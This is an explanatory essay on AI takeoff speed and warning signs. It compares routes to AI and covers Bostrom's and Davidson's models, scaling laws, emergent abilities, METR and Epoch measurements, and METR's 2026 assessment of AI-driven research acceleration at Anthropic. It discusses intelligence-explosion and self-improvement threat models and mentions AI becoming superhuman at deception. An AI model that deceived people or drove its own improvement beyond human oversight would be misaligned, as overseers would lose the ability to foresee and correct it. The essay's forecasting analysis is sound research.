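# How Takeoff Speed and Warning Signs Would Differ Under Other Approaches to AI

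## What are takeoff speed and warning signs, and which routes to AI are compared?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A slower takeoff would give governments, companies and the public more time to notice trouble and respond. Warning signs could also give them more time. A warning sign is any observable fact that lets outsiders infer that a dangerous capability or behaviour is near. It can be a trend, an economic effect, an incident or a precursor, meaning a weaker system or partial result from which people could have foreseen what came later.

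AI reached its present level mainly through large language models trained with ever more computing power. Researchers have also worked in other paradigms, or broad ways of building AI, and some of these led the field for decades. If one of them had come near human level first, the last stretch of progress might have been faster or slower, and easier or harder to see from outside. The same could be true if a new method overtakes language models.

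### Five routes

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next fragment of text. This is imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what humans wrote or did. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the system. Researchers have fitted scaling laws for this route, formulas that predict a system's performance from its size, data or compute, and forecasters can extrapolate from them.

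A search program generates possible sequences of moves, scores where each one leads, and picks the best. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played this way. Much of a search program's strength comes from how many possibilities it can examine in the time allowed. A general intelligence built on search would also have needed a good model of the world to search through, because tasks like running a company don't come with a list of legal moves as chess does.

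Agents trained from scratch learn by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples to copy. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess, Go and shogi and improved by playing against itself. Extending this route to general AI would mean training agents in increasingly rich simulated worlds until general ability emerged. Nothing in the method ties such agents to human ways of doing things or to human-level ability.

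In a symbolic system, people write knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and the program draws inferences from them. The expert systems of the 1980s did this for narrow professional tasks, and the Cyc project, begun in 1984, aimed to do it for common sense. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, tentatively counts this approach ("knowledge engineering") as one of AI's three major paradigms so far, along with deep search and deep learning.

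In brain emulation, engineers would scan a particular brain in detail and build a computer model that reproduces how it works, instead of designing a mind themselves. The Conversation's 2014 outline, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, says this route needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. It also predicts that the work would first lead to machines that borrow some of the brain's design without copying any particular person's, then to a crude, distorted, roughly human mind, and only then to a faithful copy.

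The routes overlap in practice. AlphaZero combines search with learning, and today's language models are trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

### Speed, discontinuity and visibility

Researchers define a "slow" takeoff in different ways, and AI Impacts, a research group, compares two of the definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could therefore take only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

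Speed is also different from discontinuity. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. Progress can be very fast without one, as when a quantity grows tenfold every year and so stays on its trend. A discontinuity can also happen during a slow takeoff, if one big jump stops short of the dangerous level and ordinary progress resumes.

Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends on the metric. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives an example it calls cartoonish, in which ten times more compute raises a future language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%. Measured by accuracy, this would be ordinary progress. But if the less accurate model could plan a day ahead and write news articles, while the more accurate one could plan a year ahead and run a company, the same advance would be an enormous jump in usefulness.

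*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains why steady AI progress can look sudden to outsiders. If the economy is divided into a part that AI drives and everything else, the AI part can grow steadily for years while still too small to noticeably affect the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest stays constant. Total output then grows by 0.4% in the first year, 2% in the second, 10% in the third, 44% in the fourth and 154% in the fifth. Although the AI part grows at a constant rate, total output more than doubles in a single year with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff isn't slow by Christiano's test. Somebody watching only GDP would get perhaps two years of notice, compared with five for somebody watching the AI part.

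### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom proposes a simple equation for how quickly a system improves:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system, measured by the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Predictions about takeoff speed come from assumptions about these two quantities, not from the definitions alone, and a different route to AI could change either quantity.

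If the system does its own research, its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence $I$. If recalcitrance stays constant, then $dI/dt = kI$ and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to $1/I$, then $dI/dt = kI^2$, and intelligence follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher David Thorstad shows how fast this growth is in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In Bostrom's worked version, which adds a constant human effort to the system's own, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

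Bostrom's support for falling recalcitrance is partly historical. If computer systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have required less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. Economists estimate that the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace by using vastly more labour and capital. On that evidence, recalcitrance was rising, which removes the main empirical support for hyperbolic growth.

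Bostrom describes another way recalcitrance could be low. If one key insight eludes programmers for a long time, the system could leap from below human level to far above it once they find it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the assumption that a single insight would be enough "grossly implausible" and inconsistent with AI's slow, steady progress so far. That progress came from the methods researchers pursued, so it is weaker evidence about a method nobody has found yet.

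### From a gap in compute to a time in years

Nobody knows how to measure $I$, so Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses effective compute instead. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If an algorithm gets twice as much out of each operation, effective compute doubles, just as it would with twice the hardware.

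Davidson's framework rests on a strong, explicit assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps absurdly large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later research only lowers that amount. Human-level AI then arrives by improving and scaling the current kind of machine learning, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". That assumption may not hold in a history where another paradigm led, so the framework can't simply carry over to the other routes, but it does give a baseline to compare them with.

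Within the framework, time is distance divided by speed. The distance is the capability gap: the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from one stated level of ability to a higher one. Call it $G$. Suppose that physical compute in the largest training run grows by a factor $c$ each year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor $a$. After $T$ years effective compute has grown by a factor of $(c \times a)^T$, and the crossing is complete when this equals $G$. Taking logarithms gives

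$$T \approx \frac{\log_{10} G}{\log_{10} c + \log_{10} a}$$

The numerator is the number of powers of ten in the gap, and the denominator is the number that effective compute gains each year. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the denominator is 0.70 + 0.48, or about 1.18. A 10,000-fold gap then takes 4 ÷ 1.18, or about 3.4 years, to close, and a 100-fold gap takes about 1.7 years. Both growth rates are illustrative and come from the language-model era. A world that had pursued symbolic systems might never have bought computers at that pace.

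Davidson assumes slower growth. In a toy calculation where only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows tenfold about every two years, so a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to cross. A fuller simulation includes AI automating research, which increasingly speeds up progress, and gives about five years with best-guess inputs. When Davidson runs the simulation many times with varied inputs, the median is about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 0.8 and a one-in-ten chance of more than 12.5. That median is close to the 3.4 years above only by coincidence, because the rule assumes faster growth and leaves out the speedup from AI automating research.

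These times also cover a different range of AI capability. Davidson measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate 100%, which is roughly where takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins. Davidson guesses that going from human level to superintelligence would then take less than a year, because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. The rule works for any range, provided somebody states the two levels and can estimate the gap between them.

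That estimate is the weak point. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible, and different kinds of evidence suggest different answers. The training run for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was about 300 times larger than the run for its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Brain size suggests a factor of about 100. A 10% bigger brain goes with roughly 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times bigger would add 120, an extrapolation Davidson admits is heroic, and a model ten times the size might need a hundred times the training compute. These guesses have some evidence behind them, but the evidence on scale comes from language models and animals. Nobody has made a comparable estimate starting from, say, a rule-based system that could do a fifth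 of the world's office work.

The framework is also weak at predicting the milestones a worried outsider would most want to foresee. Davidson says it can project when AI could automate 30% of research and development, but not when a system will become superhuman at deception.

### Four positions

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project summarizes four positions in the debate in a table. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson is an economist. The sceptic is not a specific person. In the table, an intelligence explosion means that AI speeds up AI progress until the rate becomes nearly vertical over a large range. The growth entries describe the world economy once human-level AI has matured.

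| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around human level, self-improvement aside? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Roughly hyperbolic, no significant intermediate doublings | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
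| Capability spread over many systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even Hanson, who expects neither an explosion nor a discontinuity, expects the economy to double in weeks to months. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion but disagree about what comes before it, which determines how much warning anyone gets.

In the project's model, the route to human-level AI has no direct effect on whether an intelligence explosion eventually happens, because if the first kind of human-level AI can't produce one and another kind can, somebody will eventually build the other kind. The route does affect the chance of a discontinuity. Some designs may do little until the last part is in place, and there may be a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power has already been built than a newly discovered method needs. The number of remaining breakthroughs matters too. If only a few stand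 between today's AI and human level, each accounts for much of the remaining progress and the last may be a leap, whereas if there are a hundred, the last is a small step. The project expects fewer for an extension of deep learning than for brain emulation, though it has no settled definition of a breakthrough.

Thorstad makes the sceptic's case at length. It begins with a burden of proof: sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Then there is the record of research generally, where good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won over forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after inflation. Bottlenecks matter as well, since speeding up nine-tenths of a process without limit makes the whole only ten times faster. Factories, energy and the size of atoms impose physical limits. Finally, performance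 tends to rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding and the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. (Elo is a measure of playing strength computed from wins and losses; a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.)

Little of this depends on the route to AI. Thorstad argues that ideas run out because of the problem itself, regardless of who is working on it, so brain emulations and language models would face the same dwindling supply of ideas.

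Thorstad disputes that growth would continue until machines are orders of magnitude beyond humans, but he grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" past current knowledge. Davidson's simulation already includes diminishing returns and bottlenecks, and it still gives a median of three years for the run-up to human level. What happens after that depends heavily on how much algorithmic efficiency improves with each doubling of cumulative software research, which Davidson estimates at about 1.25 doublings. AI doing its own software research would go faster and faster if this figure were above one and nothing else ran short, but would gradually slow down if it were below one. Davidson calls the data behind the estimate massively uncertain, so it doesn't settle the matter, and a shortage of computers for experiments could slow progress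 even if the estimate is right.

### Evidence about a history that did not happen

Several kinds of evidence bear on what would have happened if the money of the last forty years had gone to symbolic AI, though nobody can rerun those years to check.

The most solid evidence is the record of each route that people pursued, such as decades of ratings for chess programs, learning curves for game-playing agents, and the growth of hand-built knowledge bases. These are measurements, but mostly of narrow tasks. They are also biased, because a route that fell out of favour lost researchers and computers, so its record may reflect neglect as much as the method's limits.

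Models such as Davidson's turn measurements into projections. They're useful for finding out which inputs matter and for varying one input, such as the size of the gap, while holding the others fixed. But they can't supply the inputs for a paradigm that nobody scaled up.

Past cases of one technology replacing another, in AI and elsewhere, give a rough idea of how often switching methods produces a jump. But people remember and write up the dramatic cases, so a fair count has to start from a list made by someone who didn't know which cases had jumps.

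Some arguments rely on how a system's parts fit together rather than on history. They ask whether an unfinished system would partly work, as half a rulebook can still answer some questions, or not work at all, like half an aeroplane. For a route that has never come near human level, most of the available arguments may be of this kind. They are conjecture, and they are better at suggesting whether progress would be gradual or sudden than at predicting when it would happen.

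## How well do scaling laws predict what a language model will do?

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss very well. The loss measures how badly the model guesses the next token, which is a fragment of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1 means about 37%.

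A forecast of a language model's loss is relevant to takeoff only if it also gives advance warning of the model's abilities, and predicting abilities from loss is much less reliable than predicting loss itself.

### Fitting the curve

Researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of models nobody has trained yet. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with networks ranging from 768 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 1.5 billion. As long as data was plentiful, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and the network's shape hardly mattered. They had no solid theory of why the trend held and pointed out that it had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

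Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and reached a different conclusion about how to use extra compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times bigger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann's team would increase both by about the same factor. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the fixed training schedule in the earlier work, which made short training runs look worse than they could have been.

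They fitted this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, and no model can get below it. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

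To test the recipe, Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so ten times Chinchilla's compute pays for about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens. Putting both cases into the formula gives:

| | Floor | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
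| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07, or less than 4%, and raises the typical probability given to the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%. But the avoidable part of the loss, the part above the floor, falls by almost 30%. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it could significantly improve ability.

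The floor is hard to estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann's team had rounded the published constants too heavily and that their fitting software had stopped too early. The new fit puts the floor at 1.82 and predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, falling to 1.92 with ten times the compute. Both fits predict only a small gain from that tenfold increase, but their floors differ by more than the gain. The correction did not change the practical advice, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms again.

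Small differences in loss can still matter a lot. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but only 300 billion training tokens. The two fits put its loss at 1.99 and 2.00, which makes Chinchilla better by 0.03 to 0.06. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher, a gap that the formula could not have predicted.

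### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI tested the method on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Shortly after training began, its researchers predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate.

They also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, as measured by a problem set called HumanEval. This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered their predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

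This is impressive, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method extrapolates the logarithm of the success rate, and zero has no logarithm, so it works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It can forecast how much a weak ability will improve, but not whether an ability that small models never show will appear, which may be what a worried outsider most wants to know about a dangerous capability.

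OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out, bigger models had been doing worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%, an improvement that OpenAI does not report having forecast.

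Outsiders couldn't have made even the successful predictions, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training compute and data secret. Its charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 instead of giving the actual figure. The scaling law gave useful advance notice only to OpenAI, which owned the small models and had planned the large one.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide jumps in ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

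Arithmetic is the best-known case. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model family, did not improve sharply until about 10²³ FLOP, so a prediction based on GPT-3's threshold would have been wrong by a factor of five.

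GPT-3's developers also misjudged the effect of scale on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their largest model did no better than chance when given a single example, and they suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with roughly eight times GPT-3's compute, and the added scale was enough to beat chance.

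*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many sudden jumps in models' abilities result from how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^5$. If $p$ rises in equal steps from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.03% to 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%. A test that counts only perfect answers will show almost no progress and then a sharp rise, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

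They tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth rather than sudden. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, the small models scored above chance, which the earlier tests had been too short to show. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks or none on multiple-choice questions. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough pass mark.

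This is strong evidence that scoring explains many of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them, and later work suggests that it doesn't. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks performance rises sharply only once loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that were trained to add and differed only in their random starting conditions. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so chance can help determine whether a model of a given size acquires a skill. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains only some of the jumps and leaves open which ones reflect a real change inside the model.

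### When only a finished task counts

Even if the critics of emergence were right about every case, someone who needs a task done properly would still experience a jump, because a mostly complete invoice or a mostly complete break-in to a computer network may be worth nothing. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply to the critics that in arithmetic only the right answer matters.

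Long tasks make the effect stronger. If a task has 100 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. Steps in real tasks aren't independent, since a model may fix its earlier mistakes or build on them, so these figures would be unreliable as forecasts.

The example does show how a forecaster could predict an otherwise surprising jump, by measuring small models' success rate on each step, extrapolating it, and working out when models will start to complete whole tasks. But the forecaster has to know which task to watch, how many steps it has and how errors in one step affect the next. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, objects that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict when a given score will jump, so in that sense the abilities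 remain unpredictable. Wei also notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers never specify these abilities, because they only train the model to predict the next word. Forecasters may therefore have no test ready for such an ability.

### How large are the errors?

Researchers have since tried to predict "downstream" performance, meaning scores on actual tasks, directly, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely.

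More flexible methods predict performance better than the fixed formula does. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a neural network that learns from the histories of many openly available models. Across 66 tasks, the network's accuracy predictions were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve. Performance on some of those tasks levelled off or got worse with scale, so no simple family of curves fits them all.

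Even with an average error of 2%, the method may not give reliable warning, because the average can hide a few large misses, and those are the surprises. The method also relies on a record of how accuracy has changed so far, so it needs a test that already exists and a model that has already taken it.

Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examines predictions for OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 30 tasks. Near the end of training, the model's scores varied from one saved copy to the next, which limits how precise a forecast can reliably be. The amount of variation differed a lot between tasks. Trivia questions with short exact answers were easier to predict than averages over many tasks, so combining tests into one index doesn't always make prediction easier.

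These laws all describe training on text. The reinforcement learning that follows has its own scaling laws, which are less settled, so a forecast of loss covers only part of what makes current models capable.

A developer can use the loss law to estimate roughly how much the next training run will lower the loss, and what it will cost, before paying for it. Davidson's best guess for the capability gap is a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. If that increase started from Chinchilla and were all physical compute, the loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.75 under Hoffmann's formula, or from 1.97 to about 1.85 under the corrected fit. Both are long extrapolations, and even if one of them is exactly right, nobody knows which jobs a model with that loss could do.

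## What warning have language models given in practice?

Language models have improved gradually on broad averages of ability, but much less so on individual tests. Their progress became less visible to the public during 2026, when developers used their strongest models internally for months before any outsider could try them. Even gradual, public signs are of little use unless somebody acts on them, and people have a mixed record of doing so.

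### Two measures of general progress

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, measures their ability by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed experts on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself runs.

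The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, but 89 days from 2024 onward.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes a different approach and combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two measures look like this side by side:

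| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 155 |

Both trends gave real warning, though METR's published trend turned out to be too cautious. Anyone who extended the seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have expected a horizon of a little over three hours by February 2026. Even the faster four-month doubling that METR thought possible gives only seven or so. (A correction in March 2026 cut recent models' values by up to 20%, which doesn't change the picture.)

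Epoch AI found that the best score on its index also began rising faster, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 a year afterwards. The change came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. To check for acceleration, Epoch AI fitted several curves to data from 2023 onward and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures of ability it tried showed strong evidence of acceleration, and a pair of straight lines gave the best predictions.

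The second of those lines has been easy to extrapolate. A line through o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 reaches 162.4 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out and scored 162.5. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch's margin of error for Fable 5 is about three points either way. By November the same line reaches about 169, while Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, puts the best model at 174. That gap equals about four months of progress. It could be the start of a steeper climb or one unusually good model, but it's far too small to count as a discontinuity.

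There are reasons not to rely too heavily on either measure. *General capability*, an essay on the problem of measuring AI progress, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores on the index, so a straight line doesn't prove that models' capabilities are growing steadily.

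A cruder problem with METR's measure, the best-known public gauge of AI autonomy, is that its tasks are now too short to give clear readings for the most capable models. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and all of them involved software or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and METR's March 2026 evaluation put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. METR needs longer tasks to extend the scale, but timing skilled people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive.

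A 50% success rate is also a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models. An employer who needed dependable work and a security official worried about one lucky success would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about how much the model had advanced.

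### A test that jumped

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling this a "meaningful step change".

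Between March and July, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose sixtyfold, while the best score on Epoch's index rose from 158.6 to 162.5, a typical gain for four months. The two results are compatible because an ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out the rules, remember them and plan with them. As with other tasks that need many correct steps, the score can jump even if each skill improves steadily. An average over fifty tests hides these jumps because they happen at different times on different tests, so it is the wrong measure for an outsider worried about one particular ability.

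ARC Prize published each result promptly, but the public had only six weeks between the first score that should have attracted attention and the one that passed 60%.

The set-up of the test also hid some ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had puzzled the company's researchers. The official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, didn't let the model keep its earlier reasoning or condense a long history. With both settings on, Sol's scores tripled, and it finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

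Astra's score again depended on the harness. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same basic interface, so it is the fair figure to compare with the earlier scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with a harness that uses the developer's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for advertising the higher number. That criticism is right for a comparison over time, but the 99.9% is the better measure of what the model can do when its developer sets it up properly.

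### What outsiders could not see

All these measurements require access to the model. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic, including scores for models the company hadn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

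On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its rough guess was that 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their own work.

Someone looking only at the released models would probably have missed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October.

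The finding could still be wrong. When METR added other companies' models to the comparison, the speed-up fell to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic had been behind in 2025 and was catching up, but it may be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

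Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so make the danger worse. That argument is hard to dismiss, but it also means that the better a company understands why its models are improving so fast, the less it will want to disclose the reasons.

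Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research was softer than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

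Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thinks they may already have crossed that threshold. METR published the review almost four months later, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. METR had already found in May that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

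### How forecasters did

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. To qualify, an AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Those dates can't be checked yet, but the institute also compares expectations with benchmark results, and it says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

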